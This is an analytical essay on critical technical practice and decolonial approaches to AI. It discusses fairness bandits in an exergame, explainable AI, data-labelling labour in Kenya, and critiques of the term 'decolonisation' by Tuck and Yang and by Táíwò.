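In *Improving Fairness in Adaptive Social Exergames via Shapley Bandits* (2023), Gray, Villareale, Zhu and colleagues call this the Greedy Bandit Problem. They had noticed it in data from an earlier 21-day trial with 53 people. For each person, they took the percentile rank for effort, measured in steps, and subtracted the percentile rank for how often the algorithm had chosen that person's best option. People with a larger gap tended to miss slightly more sessions, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation and could easily arise by chance in a group of that size.

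Their remedy uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit within a team. For player i in a team of n people:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the player's teammates, including the empty group, and v is what a group achieves. It equals the average of what player i adds on arrival when the team assembles one person at a time, taken over every possible order. This measure is appealing because it can capture a player's influence on others. Gray and colleagues give the example of a newcomer who walks 12,000 steps a day and whose teammates then rise from 10,000 to 11,000 each. The newcomer deserves some credit for the teammates' extra steps.

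They couldn't observe how every possible sub-team would have performed, so they estimated each sub-team's performance by adding up its members' steps. This defeats most of the purpose of using the Shapley formula, because when a group's result is the sum of its members' steps, each member's Shapley value is just their own step count.

The Shapley bandit then compares two shares for each player:

disparity = | share of total contribution − share of favourable choices |

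Suppose that after nine rounds player 1 has contributed 27,500 steps and received the favourable option five times, while player 2 has contributed 32,800 steps and received it four times. Player 1 has supplied 45.6 per cent of the steps and received 55.6 per cent of the favourable options. Each player's disparity, the gap between their two shares, is 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Favouring player 1 again would raise the total to 0.288, and favouring player 2 would cut it to 0.088. The algorithm therefore gives player 2 the option that seems to suit them best.

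This rule also contains a value judgement. It distributes attention in proportion to steps, so a player who walks little because of an illness receives less. An equal split would be just as easy to program. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out what a person contributes just by taking part.

The first test was a simulation. Gray, Zhu and Ontañón, in *Distribution Fairness in Multiplayer AI Using Shapley Constraints*, ran a million simulated games and found that the Shapley bandit cost only 0.75 per cent of the average reward. They also gave their simulated players a tendency to skip sessions when they felt badly treated:

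chance of missing a session = 0.157 + 0.1394 × perceived disparity

The numbers came from the earlier human trial. A simulated player who feels fairly treated misses about 16 per cent of sessions, and one who perceives a disparity of 0.5 misses about 23 per cent. The simulation is a reasonable way to estimate how much is lost by applying the fairness rule. It can't show that unfair treatment drives people away, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulated players.

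Gray and colleagues recruited 46 people at an American university to spend 21 days playing *Step Heroes*, a phone game in which real steps help a team defend a forest.

| | Random choices | Greedy bandit | Shapley bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Average daily steps, compared with baseline | −69 | +171 | −313 |
| Average motivation after a session | 1.316 | 1.400 | 1.451 |
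| Missed sessions | not given | 26% | 25% |

None of the differences in steps was statistically significant. Motivation was significantly higher with the Shapley bandit than with random choices, but not significantly higher than with the greedy bandit. In the surveys, 42 per cent of participants in the Shapley group described a positive effect on their motivation, compared with 27 per cent in the greedy group, though about a quarter of participants didn't answer.

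The paper's abstract credits the Shapley bandit with better retention of users. The rates of missed sessions don't support that, since they were 26 and 25 per cent and the difference was not significant. The claim relies instead on a correlation. In the greedy group, people with a larger gap between effort and treatment again missed slightly more sessions (0.16), while in the Shapley group they missed fewer (−0.39). Gray and colleagues report this difference as significant. Fisher's test, a common way of comparing two correlations, gives a p-value of about 0.15 for groups of 14 and 18, so whether the difference is significant depends on the choice of test. Even if the finding holds, it concerns which people skipped sessions and doesn't show that people skipped fewer overall.

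The Shapley bandit is still a useful case because a criticism changed a working system. Someone noticed that adding up steps could sacrifice one player to another, and the team changed what the algorithm optimises. There is little evidence that this affected people's lives. Participants may have felt somewhat more motivated than with random choices, but nobody showed that they walked more or stayed longer.

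### Explanations and the people around a model

Researchers in explainable AI try to give people understandable reasons for a system's output. Ehsan and Riedl came to Agre's method after building an explainable system themselves. It played *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and it generated a sentence to justify each move. They trained it on comments from people who explained their own moves while playing, and eventually had more than 2,000 comments from 60 players.

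They compared two versions. One based its explanations only on the small area around the frog that the game-playing program used. The other drew on the whole screen and gave fuller explanations, which could include things the program had not used. People who watched the videos generally preferred the fuller explanations because these helped them predict the frog's behaviour. A team aiming for user satisfaction would therefore have chosen the version less faithful to the program's actual decisions.

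Designers usually want users to trust the system, so they write explanations that encourage acceptance. In their reflective proposal, Ehsan and Riedl ask whether some explanations should encourage reasonable doubt instead. They describe radiologists whose scans arrive in an order set by an AI system. If the system ranks an emergency patient too low, a persuasive explanation makes things worse. They leave open what an explanation that prompts doubt would look like and how to evaluate one. A sensible evaluation would have to count the good rankings that radiologists reject as well as the bad ones they catch.

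Ehsan and Riedl also question the assumption that explainability is a property of the model. In another scenario, an engineer has to decide how much computing capacity to rent. Too little may crash the company's service, and too much wastes money. The AI system recommends an amount and justifies it with past usage. But the engineer answers to colleagues who will live with the result, and may want to know what they think. Ehsan and Riedl suggested an experiment in which one group would see only the technical explanation and another would also see colleagues' reactions.

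Ehsan and four co-authors developed this idea in 2021 under the name social transparency. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes a system that attaches to its output a record of who did what with it, when and why. In the example, an AI system suggests a price to a salesperson, who can also see how colleagues handled earlier suggestions. Developers can add this to a product without altering the model, even one whose workings are secret, which makes it one of the more practical ideas to come out of this tradition. But because the model stays the same, if it has the wrong target, a record of colleagues' decisions helps only when some of them noticed and objected. If they all went along with it, the record will make a bad suggestion look well supported.

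*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) goes further and recommends that users who don't understand an output be able to ask a human expert, such as a data analyst or a developer. This would require paying for staff time more than changing the software.

### Makers and critics

The term now covers many kinds of work. Van Geenen, van Es and Gray (2023), in *Pluralising Critical Technical Practice*, trace it through human-computer interaction, media art, teaching, the digital humanities and several other fields. They welcome this variety and speak of practices in the plural. The variety has surely helped the idea spread, and Agre never prescribed a fixed method. But it also creates a problem similar to the one Agre complained about with the term "planning". If an artwork, a seminar and a rewritten algorithm all count as critical technical practice,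 nobody can say whether critical technical practice works, only whether a particular version did.

The versions differ most over who should do the criticising. Agre envisaged one person with a split identity who would both build and criticise. Blackwell aspires to do both, but he doubts that many people can and says the aspiration is perhaps unrealistic. He worked for 12 years as an AI engineer, designed an emergency-response system for the London Underground, and is now a professor of interdisciplinary design at Cambridge. In his experience, the deepest division in universities is between people who make things and people who criticise them, and it cuts across the sciences and the humanities.

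Agre's career supports the doubt. He gave up programming because he felt he had said all he could through it, and he wrote in 1997 that the middle way between building and critique was probably no longer for him. Even on Pengi, Chapman had done most of the programming.

An obvious solution is to put makers and critics in the same team. In reflexive data science, social researchers and machine learning developers share a software environment and use their disagreements, for instance over whether two items in a dataset are comparable, to prompt reflection. Blackwell warns that one discipline in a collaboration can end up merely serving the other. An ethicist who joins after the team has settled on its target will probably be left with peripheral tasks such as writing the help text. Ehsan and Riedl add that working properly with a community such as radiologists takes time and money and may delay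 publications, which is a deterrent for junior researchers.

A critic needs access to the system as well as skill and temperament. The researchers who studied Clue and the Oura ring were customers and could not change either model. Zhu belonged to the team that developed the fitness app, the only one of the three products whose algorithm the critics were able to rewrite.

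## Decolonial machine learning: the diagnosis and the three tactics

Agre wrote for researchers who question their own field. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed and colleagues keep his method but add to the people a developer has to consider, including workers abroad who label data and citizens of countries where firms try out unfinished products. They argue that the industry's dealings with these people often continue colonial relationships, and that developers who know this history can foresee harms that other teams discover only after launch. One way to examine that claim is to ask what such developers would do differently.

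### Three views of decolonisation

Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, which ends foreign rule, from structural decolonisation, which undoes coloniality. They describe three views of structural decolonisation, each of which would lead a team to different projects.

Suppose a company wants to build a medical chatbot for Kenya. A team that took the decentring view would start from Kenyan problems and Kenyan knowledge, and might decide that a chatbot is the wrong thing to build. A team that took the additive-inclusive view would keep the usual methods but might let Kenyan nurses define a good answer. A team that took the engagement view would first ask which Kenyans the chatbot would serve and which it would leave out. Mohamed and colleagues don't choose between the three views, but the engagement view best fits most of their practical proposals, which leave machine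 learning techniques in place.

They also borrow the model of centre and periphery, which dependency theorists used to connect colonial history with present-day poverty. In their version, a technology company can be a centre, with consumers and civic groups at its periphery. This makes the model flexible, but it also groups a Californian who uses a chatbot with a Kenyan who labels its training data, although their positions are very different. Mohamed and colleagues warn that careless use of the model reduces people's lives to "West and the rest". The model works best when applied to one decision at a time, by asking who makes the decision and who is affected by it.

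### Five sites of coloniality

Mohamed and colleagues divide algorithmic coloniality into three forms. In algorithmic oppression, automated systems help keep one social group below another. In algorithmic exploitation, companies and institutions take unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised. In algorithmic dispossession, rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate these forms with five examples, which they call "sites".

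| Form | Site | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression | Decision systems | Hate-speech detectors that mark Black and queer vernacular as toxic; airport scanners that flag trans travellers |
| Exploitation | Ghost work (hidden data labelling) | Very low pay in countries with limited labour law |
| Exploitation | Beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya; Palantir's policing software in New Orleans, without public approval |
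| Dispossession | AI governance | Ethics guidelines with little input from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America |
| Dispossession | International development | "AI for good" projects that treat communities as recipients |

The paper describes beta-testing as ethics dumping, which means exporting research or products to places where people have less protection. A related term, ethics shirking, refers to firms doing no more to protect people from harm than the law requires.

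The governance cases are less one-sided than the word "dispossession" implies. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they felt it did not reflect their priorities. Mohamed and colleagues cite this as a sign that richer countries write the rules. It also shows that large countries at the periphery can refuse, an option that data labellers and patients usually don't have.

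### Ghost work in Kenya

Mohamed and colleagues discuss ghost work in general terms, granting that it brings income and flexible hours as well as poor conditions. Muldoon and Wu's *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (2023) gives a detailed case drawn from press reporting.

OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco firm, to help keep descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide out of ChatGPT's answers. Sama's employees in Kenya read and labelled such passages in nine-hour shifts. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, depending on performance. That was 5 to 13 per cent less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, although the gap shrinks if the minimum wage is a before-tax figure. Workers said the material had left them mentally scarred. Sama describes itself as an ethical AI company and claims to have lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out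 of poverty.

An economist could explain this without mentioning colonialism. Labelling is cheapest where wages are low and workers have few protections, so firms go there. The remedies would be higher pay, shorter shifts, counselling and better enforcement of labour law.

Mohamed and colleagues also make a claim about causes, citing research that connects colonial history to present-day labour regulation and economic inequality. Muldoon and Wu add that colonial administrations divided work by race, reserving wages and authority for white people, and that the AI industry has kept much of this pattern. Its well-paid engineering jobs are mostly in rich Western countries, while its insecure labelling jobs are mostly elsewhere.

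Their evidence on location is weaker than it looks. They report that the largest concentrations of online pieceworkers outside the United States are in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines. All five are former colonies, but so are most populous countries with low wages, and the list might look much the same if firms had only searched for cheap labour. A better test would compare countries with similar wages, schooling and internet access but different colonial histories. Language complicates even that comparison, because a firm that looks for English speakers is partly selecting for countries once ruled by Britain or the United States, even if unintentionally.

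A team that accepted the colonial diagnosis would still raise labellers' pay and shorten their shifts, but it would also ask who writes the labelling rules and who profits from the result. A labeller in Nairobi who applies a definition of abuse from San Francisco contributes judgement but has no say in the definition. The team could let labellers challenge the categories or give them a share of later revenue. But counselling and shorter shifts are probably more urgent for someone who spends nine hours a day reading about torture.

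### What colonial history adds

Colonial history is more informative in another of the paper's cases. Mohamed and colleagues report that predictive tools for child welfare in New Zealand initially targeted Māori families. New Zealand is a rich country with working regulators, so weak regulation does little to explain why officials started there. A long history of institutional racism explains it better, and also gives developers a specific reason to distrust the data. If officials record only real cases, then for each group:

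recorded rate = true rate of harm × share of cases that officials find

Suppose harm occurs in 2 per cent of families in both groups, but officials detect half of the cases in the group they watch closely and a quarter of those in the other. The records will show rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, and a model trained on them will treat the closely watched group as twice as dangerous. Any good statistician knows that records can mislead in this way, but the team can learn from local history which records to suspect and in which direction they are likely to be wrong.

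Weak data protection in Kenya and Nigeria already helps to explain the Cambridge Analytica case, so history adds less to its design lessons. Mohamed and colleagues ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies. That is a fair question for journalists and regulators, but answering it wouldn't change the software.

A simple division into colonisers and colonised can also mislead. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) traces gaps in language models to colonial language practices. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but hardly appears on the platforms that supply much of the training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large presence. But Iceland was itself under Danish rule until the twentieth century, and independent Indonesia chose Indonesian, not Javanese, as its national language. National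 wealth and language policy since independence must account for part of the gap.

### Critical technical practice, with history added

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarised the paper soon after it came out, called for decolonial theory to be made comprehensible to developers. The names of the three tactics illustrate the problem, since few engineers would know how to act on "the renewal of affective and political communities". Mohamed and colleagues seldom connect a tactic to a stage of a project, but most of their proposals fit a stage fairly naturally.

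Mohamed and colleagues' version of Agre's critical technical practice covers fairness, safety, diversity, policy and resistance. The safety discussion is the easiest to apply. AI safety researchers distinguish the ideal specification (what people want a system to do) from the revealed specification (what it actually does), and try to close the gap between them. Mohamed and colleagues ask who had the power to define the ideal. During problem formulation, before choosing a proxy, a developer would therefore write down whose idea of a good outcome the target represents and who else will be subject to it.

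Evaluating a model's fairness also requires deciding which groups the fairness measure protects. A team that compares error rates by race and sex, as American researchers commonly do, could release a lending model in India without comparing them by caste. Mohamed and colleagues want analysis to go beyond North American and European categories of identity, which would catch that omission.

The resistance item is to use machine learning to examine institutions, which reverses the usual direction of scrutiny. The paper's example is a 2019 study by Irene Chen and others of how hospital mortality and psychiatric readmission differ by race, gender and type of insurance. A developer could do this with ordinary tools and hospital records, and it is among the paper's most concrete suggestions.

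The paper gives no procedure for acting on the answers. For example, it does not specify who may reject a target that serves the client but harms the people being scored.

### Reverse tutelage and the toxicity scorer

The second tactic draws on the history of colonised people changing opinion in the colonising countries through revolt, activism and organisation. Colonisers were thus learning from the people they claimed to be teaching. Mohamed and colleagues want AI developers to make such learning deliberate, through dialogue, documentation and design.

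Dialogue belongs at the start of a project. They cite Payal Arora, who questioned the evidence on which privacy research rests. A developer who followed her example would find out how people in a given place share phones and what they want to keep private before designing a consent screen. They use "design" to mean involving affected people while the team can still change the system, for instance through citizens' juries or joint work with community groups. Documentation means writing down what a dataset contains and where a model fails.

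Their example of documentation concerns a toxicity scorer, a program that estimates how likely a comment is to be abusive so that a website can hide it or send it to a moderator. The example comes from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and others on model cards, which are short published reports on a model's uses and limits. The periphery taught the centre when users affected by the scorer exposed its limitations, and later releases had documented improvements.

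This is the paper's clearest example of a tactic producing a result, but almost any company that accepts complaints could report something similar. Users supplied examples of failure when the scorer was already judging comments, and the developers still decided what counted as toxic and which complaints to act on. A stronger version would give affected groups a say when the team writes the labelling rules, so that they could decide, for example, whether a word that is an insult from outsiders is acceptable among friends. Mohamed and colleagues don't say how to choose the groups, whether to pay them, or what to do if they disagree.

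They also acknowledge that a critical viewpoint may not have driven these solutions, so the success of model cards or citizens' juries would be poor evidence that decolonial theory helps.

### Political communities

The third tactic is for developers to replace benevolence with solidarity. A benevolent team decides what a community needs and builds it, while solidarity means the community can contest the system, obtain redress and have the system withdrawn. Mohamed and colleagues want developers to support existing organisations such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together machine learning researchers from across Africa.

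Deployment is the natural stage for this. Before launch, a team could agree with a named organisation on what evidence would justify suspending the system, and then build the means to do so. It could also use contrapuntal analysis, the literary critic Edward Said's practice of reading a colonising country's texts alongside the experience of the colonised. For a child-welfare model, that might mean reading the agency's performance reports next to the complaints of the families it investigated.

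These are extrapolations, because the paper is vaguest here. It recommends political friendship, love and the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, which emphasises people's dependence on one another, but it doesn't explain how an organisation comes to represent a community or how it could force a company to listen. No individual developer can give an organisation that power, and at most a developer can avoid designing a system that nobody outside the company can stop.

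### Rival accounts of what is colonial about AI

Other writers who use the language of colonialism disagree about what the colonisers take and from whom. The best-known account is Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's theory of data colonialism, from 2019. As Muldoon and Wu summarise it, companies capture human life as data and profit from it, much as colonial powers took land and resources. This happens everywhere, including in rich countries, and mainly benefits technology elites in the United States and China. Couldry and Mejias think divisions between North and South no longer matter in the same way.

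Those divisions matter a great deal to Muldoon and Wu. They start from Quijano's colonial matrix of power, his name for the way the four dimensions of coloniality reinforce one another. They focus on the economy and knowledge, and follow AI's supply chain from mines to labellers to users. For example, they report that 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, comes from Africa. This shows a dependence on African mining, but tantalum is also used in devices that have nothing to do with AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the damage AI causes.

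The Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte gives more weight to knowledge. In her 2019 account, as Mohamed and colleagues describe it, treating data as the best way to know the world imposes particular ways of thinking and feeling and denies that other ways exist. Muldoon and Wu mention a similar complaint by the scholar Densua Mumford, that theorists of data colonialism write much about extraction but little about Europe's claim that its own knowledge was universal.

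In her 2020 essay on the algorithmic colonisation of Africa, Abeba Birhane argues that imported systems bring Western values and stunt local industry, and notes that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses. Heavy imports alone don't prove harm, since small rich countries also buy most of their software abroad. Her argument also depends on foreign products crowding out local firms or fitting local needs badly, and researchers could check both.

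These differences affect what a team would do. A team that followed Couldry and Mejias would collect less personal data, wherever its users lived. One that followed Muldoon and Wu would look at suppliers, wages and the location of profits. A company could make the first change without the second, for example by halving the data it collects from users without changing its labellers' pay. A team that followed Ricaurte would ask whether the problem should be turned into data at all, and one that followed Birhane would ask whether a local firm should build the system.

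### Reform from inside companies

Mohamed and colleagues write for people who build AI, and they believe technical work can help if it reflects the needs of those it affects. Muldoon and Wu are more sceptical. ImageNet, a standard collection of images for training computer vision systems, took 45 per cent of its pictures from the United States and only one or two per cent each from China and India. Muldoon and Wu accept that such gaps look easy to fix with better data, but see them as signs of a deeper Western dominance over what counts as knowledge. Both points can be right, since more Indian photographs would help a model recognise Indian weddings, but somebody would still have to choose the categories. Muldoon and Wu think the most important efforts are those that marginalised groups lead themselves.

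An essay in Bot Populi, an online magazine about technology and justice, criticizes company ethics frameworks more harshly. It calls them narrow technical fixes and, in many cases, part of a strategy of "ethics washing" (using ethical language to protect a reputation). It argues for systems that communities build for themselves.

*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) makes the most radical proposal. The Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe uses "disenclosure" to mean taking down the barriers that colonial rule put up around land, bodies and minds. Mollema applies the term to AI because AI strengthens digital capitalism, consumes natural resources at the expense of poorer countries, and presents Western knowledge as universal. Decolonising AI would then mean removing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI creates or reinforces.

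Mollema criticises reverse tutelage because companies in the North that "allow" people in the South to take part keep the role of generous host, which preserves the old idea of a civilising centre. He would keep the tactic only if it covered any affected group, including marginalised people in rich countries. Drawing on the South African scholar Rachel Adams, he also warns that companies and reformers can adopt decolonial language while leaving the extraction of resources unchanged.

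Isaac and Mohamed, two of the writers Mollema discusses, share part of this worry. They helped write a 2022 paper on participatory AI which, as Mollema reports, warned that industry could co-opt participation and that participation can't replace democratic decisions. The remaining disagreement is about whether partial reform is worthwhile. Mollema argues that decolonisation has limited value unless it is revolutionary. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) takes the milder position that decolonial computing need not reject existing technologies.

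The Kenyan case gives some support to each side. Sama's ethical image evidently didn't protect its workers, as Mollema would expect. But a manager who raised pay and cut shifts would have helped them at once, without changing who owns AI. Mollema's proposal offers such a manager little guidance. He leaves turning the concept into lasting change to future work, and adds that concepts should be discarded if they don't help people think about and intervene in the world.

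### From tactics to design procedures

More recent projects have tried to get closer to a method. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) proposes a participatory version of the whole AI lifecycle, informed by four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 people in total. Nine were mainly researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates. The organisers asked them how to address ethical problems and which methods had proved effective. The workshops collected expert opinion and did not test a lifecycle on a product. The participants were also nearer to the centre of AI research than to its periphery, since some were affiliated with Mila, one of Canada's main AI institutes.

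In *'DAIEM'*, Rahman, Haque and Sultana (2024) interviewed 37 sellers, buyers, delivery workers, entrepreneurs and others in Bangladesh's informal online markets, where small traders sell through Facebook and similar services. A dried-fish seller said Facebook had flagged his photographs as possibly dangerous goods. A clothing seller had pictures of saris flagged as nudity. Buyers complained that chatbots answered simple questions immediately but couldn't haggle, and one said that by the time a human replied about the price, he had usually gone to another shop.

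From the interviews, Rahman and colleagues derived a framework with six parts: autonomy and agency; resistance; locality, culture and history; rationality; materiality; and advocacy. Under resistance, for example, designers should treat bargaining and withholding prices as legitimate ways of doing business, not as deviations to correct. The researchers call the framework conceptual and say it still needs to be validated through design and deployment. So far the interviews are more useful than the framework, because a moderation team could act on them now by relabelling pictures of saris, while "rationality" is too vague to show the team what else to change.

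The interviews also expose a difficulty for reverse tutelage, because people in the periphery disagree with each other. Sellers and local start-ups were keen on automation, while buyers and both investors preferred human contact. The investors blamed the start-ups' plans on West-centred engineering courses. That may be partly true, but a seller who has to answer every customer and film separate videos for them has her own reasons to want a bot. A developer who attributed her preference to Western influence would be overruling one of the people that developers are supposed to learn from under this tactic.

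*Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a project that changed software. Institutions in the United States, Britain, the European Union and India first wrote a joint manifesto, with principles such as fair pay and community stewardship. More than 200 participants from 24 organisations then built datasets, experimented with prompts and trained LoRAs (small add-ons that adapt an existing model with little compute) in nine workshops. Each workshop built on the previous one and led to updates in two tools, one for training image models and one for generating video.

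This is close to a repeatable procedure, and it affected the finished system. The number of workshops and updates doesn't show that the tools became better for their users. To test that, cultural practitioners could judge images from the early and late versions without knowing which was which. Comparing the tools with one that had gone through nine rounds of ordinary user testing would help separate the effect of the shared manifesto from the effect of listening to users.

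## Whether machine learning can be decolonised

The three tactics assume that machine learning can serve decolonial ends once developers choose its targets and data differently. But in *It's incomprehensible* (2023), Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat argue that the two projects have conflicting aims, because machine learning abstracts away from particulars while decolonisation attends to detail and history. They also say that machine learning descends from statistics and from phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, while decolonisation began as liberation from marginalisation and abstraction.

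Suppose two patients at a clinic have the same age and diagnosis, and each has missed three appointments. One works nights and slept through them, while the other stayed away because a doctor had insulted him. Their rows in the database are identical, so a model trained on it has to give them the same score. The clinic could add a column for night shifts, but the database would always leave out some other detail. Birhane had already complained in her thesis that researchers reduce messy, ambiguous behaviour to an abstract "essence". Mohamed and colleagues describe a related dispute about knowledge. Some people think that enough data will eventually yield a complete abstraction of the world. Others think knowledge is always partial, so whoever decides what goes into a dataset exercises power.

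Abstraction can also help people whom institutions neglect. Researchers averaged data from thousands of patients, ignoring almost everything about each one, to discover that the care-management algorithm was passing over Black patients. No patient could have discovered this from her own bills. Decolonial writers also abstract when they use the word "coloniality" for both a Kenyan labelling office and a New Zealand welfare agency. Since every model drops details, it makes more sense to ask which details it drops and who suffers as a result.

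Birhane and Talat think people can still resolve the tension by situating machine learning within communities that can fill in the missing detail. At the clinic, a nurse who knows both patients could offer one an evening appointment and the other a different doctor. The model would be as abstract as before, and the arrangement would work only if the nurse had the time and authority to depart from its score. If the software automatically removed anyone with three missed appointments, her knowledge would make no difference. She might also hold a grudge against one of the families, and then a general rule would treat them better than she would.

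### What an average hides

A little arithmetic makes the problem of abstraction more exact. Suppose group A supplies 95 per cent of the data and a model gets 4 per cent of its cases wrong. Group B supplies the other 5 per cent, and the model gets 40 per cent of those wrong. The average error is:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.8% + 2.0% = 5.8%

Cutting group A's error by one point, from 4 to 3 per cent, lowers the total error by 0.95 points. To get the same improvement, the team would have to cut group B's error by 19 points, from 40 to 21 per cent, because group A is 19 times as large.

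Training can still reduce the errors for both groups at once if the model is flexible enough to treat them differently and has enough data on both. The imbalance matters when a resource such as data, computing power or the team's time is scarce. A team with one month left before launch, and a bonus that depends on the average, has a good reason to spend that month on group A.

The simplest repair is reweighting, which makes each error in group B count for more during training. If the two groups have equal weight, the model's error score starts at 22 per cent. Suppose that retraining lowers group B's error to 20 per cent but raises group A's to 6. The equal-weight score improves to 13 per cent, while the ordinary average worsens from 5.8 to 6.7 per cent. Among 10,000 people, the model makes 100 fewer mistakes about group B and 190 more about group A. Somebody has to judge whether that is a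 good exchange, and the answer depends on how each mistake affects the person concerned.

Training a separate model for each group avoids the exchange, but group B's model is then trained on only a twentieth of the data. Reweighting doesn't solve that problem either, because counting group B's 500 records 19 times gives them more influence without adding any information about the group.

Both repairs also require the team to know who belongs to group B. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, describe Indigenous Americans as "asterisk peoples" because large education and health datasets often represent them with an asterisk in place of a result, since the sample can look too small to matter. A developer working from such a dataset has no data on these groups to reweight.

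*Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers wrongly treat caste as a fixed label, when in practice it governs how people relate to one another. For example, Indian families who hire household help almost never let lower-caste helpers look after children, and upper-caste helpers don't clean the bathroom. Even a correct caste label in a dataset doesn't record rules like these. Earlier research also warned that collecting caste data could lead to further discrimination. But without that data, a lender can't easily check whether its model rejects lower-caste applicants more often.

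Reweighting is even less able to fix a wrong target. The care-management algorithm's fault was that it predicted cost, so there was no gap in accuracy to close. Mohamed and colleagues argue more broadly that a classifier can satisfy a formal definition of fairness and still produce discriminatory results, because people's idea of what is fair depends partly on politics and social circumstances.

### Whether decolonisation has to mean land

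Tuck and Yang's main argument is that decolonisation means the return of Indigenous land and life, and that the word "doesn't have a synonym". They were writing about education research in North America, where conference speakers called almost casually for "decolonising" schools or students' thinking, often without mentioning Indigenous people. They support many other kinds of social justice but think these can conflict with decolonisation. Equal rights in the United States, for instance, give minorities a fairer share of wealth built on land taken from Indigenous people.

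Their definition depends on the distinction between external and settler colonialism. External colonialism takes goods, minerals and people away to enrich the colonisers elsewhere. In settler colonialism, the colonisers stay and claim the land as their own. The model of centre and periphery doesn't fit countries such as the United States well, because there the centre and the colony occupy the same territory.

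Tuck and Yang use the phrase "settler moves to innocence" for ways of relieving guilt without giving up land, power or privilege. One such move is to call every oppressed group "colonised" without saying how each is related to settler colonialism. Mohamed and colleagues are open to this charge, since they discuss Māori families, Kenyan voters and the residents of New Orleans as cases of the same thing. Another is to treat critical awareness as if it were decolonisation. Tuck and Yang compare such awareness to harm reduction, a stopgap that limits damage, but warn that learning to be critical can feel so powerful that people mistake it for change. One example would be a machine learning team that spends a day discussing its colonial assumptions and then releases the same model.

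Mohamed and colleagues partly avoid the objection. They mention restoring land and life when they define decolonisation, but limit their paper to structural decolonisation. This makes their usage clear, but it doesn't answer Tuck and Yang, who argue that reforming knowledge and institutions is not enough to count as decolonisation. Mohamed and colleagues also describe digital spaces as "digital territories" open to extraction, the kind of metaphor Tuck and Yang oppose.

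One reply is that Tuck and Yang are mainly concerned with settler colonies and expect decolonisation to take other forms elsewhere. They suggest that where colonisers came to extract wealth, decolonisation could involve former subjects seizing that wealth. On that view, a claim by Kenyan data labellers to a share of an AI company's profits is closer to decolonisation than a fairness workshop in California. *On Epistemic Decolonization*, an essay published by the Peace and Justice Studies Association, replies that changing what counts as knowledge, when done authentically, is part of a wider practice that joins theory to action. That seems right where the wider practice exists. If an Indigenous nation used a mapping model to support a land claim, the model would contribute to decolonisation even in Tuck and Yang's sense, whereas a more accurate child-welfare score would not, even if it did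 a lot of good.

### Táíwò's case against the word

In *Against Decolonisation*, the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) also wants to restrict the word, but he reserves it for a colony becoming self-governing. He attacks a later usage, under which former colonies must renounce any idea, institution or practice with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past". He thinks this usage has turned decolonisation into a catch-all term, and that scholars can do most of the useful work without it.

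His other complaint is that people who use the term belittle those they want to free. Nigerian jùjú music has Yorùbá roots, but bands play it on electric guitars, accordions and other instruments from abroad. Táíwò sees this as a creative achievement by musicians who took what they wanted and made it their own. Anyone who objects to the guitars as colonial ignores the musicians' choice. The same goes for writers such as Wole Soyinka, who chose to write in English, and D. O. Fágúnwà, who chose Yorùbá.

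Táíwò sets four questions for anyone who wants to decolonise something:

1. Did colonialism create it, or only influence it?
2. What kind of colonialism was involved?
3. Is there another explanation for its survival, such as a decision by the formerly colonised to keep it?
4. If it does have colonial origins, how much do they matter now, given what people have since done with it?

The description "colonial" fits some AI cases better than others. It fits child-welfare scoring in New Zealand well, because one can name the settler state, the families it watched closely and the likely error in its records. It fits Cambridge Analytica's work in Kenya less well, because by 2017 the country had governed itself for more than half a century and its own legislators were partly responsible for its weak data protection. It fits machine learning as a whole least well. One of the field's basic tools, the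 method of least squares, came out of astronomy around 1800, and a link to phrenology would not show that today's methods share phrenology's faults. Táíwò points out that African anthropologists have put a discipline with colonial origins to their own uses. Researchers at the Deep Learning Indaba can do the same with machine learning. These points weaken Birhane and Talat's argument from origins, but not their argument about abstraction, which does not depend on where the mathematics came from.

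Táíwò's objection to renouncing foreign ideas doesn't apply to most of the machine learning proposals, because they keep the techniques. Mohamed and colleagues even hope for "creole technologies", which people adapt to local situations in original ways and use for purposes their makers hadn't imagined. The guitars in jùjú music would fit this description.

Ali's decolonial computing is more vulnerable to Táíwò's argument, since Ali holds that computing is colonial because it is modern. Táíwò denies that colonialism brought modernity to West Africa. *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name* (Hull, 2023) cites as evidence the Fante Confederation of 1871, in which educated West Africans embraced liberal democracy before British colonial rule began. The British then suppressed such elites. Ali could reply that Europe's modernity depended on colonial wealth, which the Fante example doesn't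 rule out. But he would still have to show how that dependence affects a particular piece of software.

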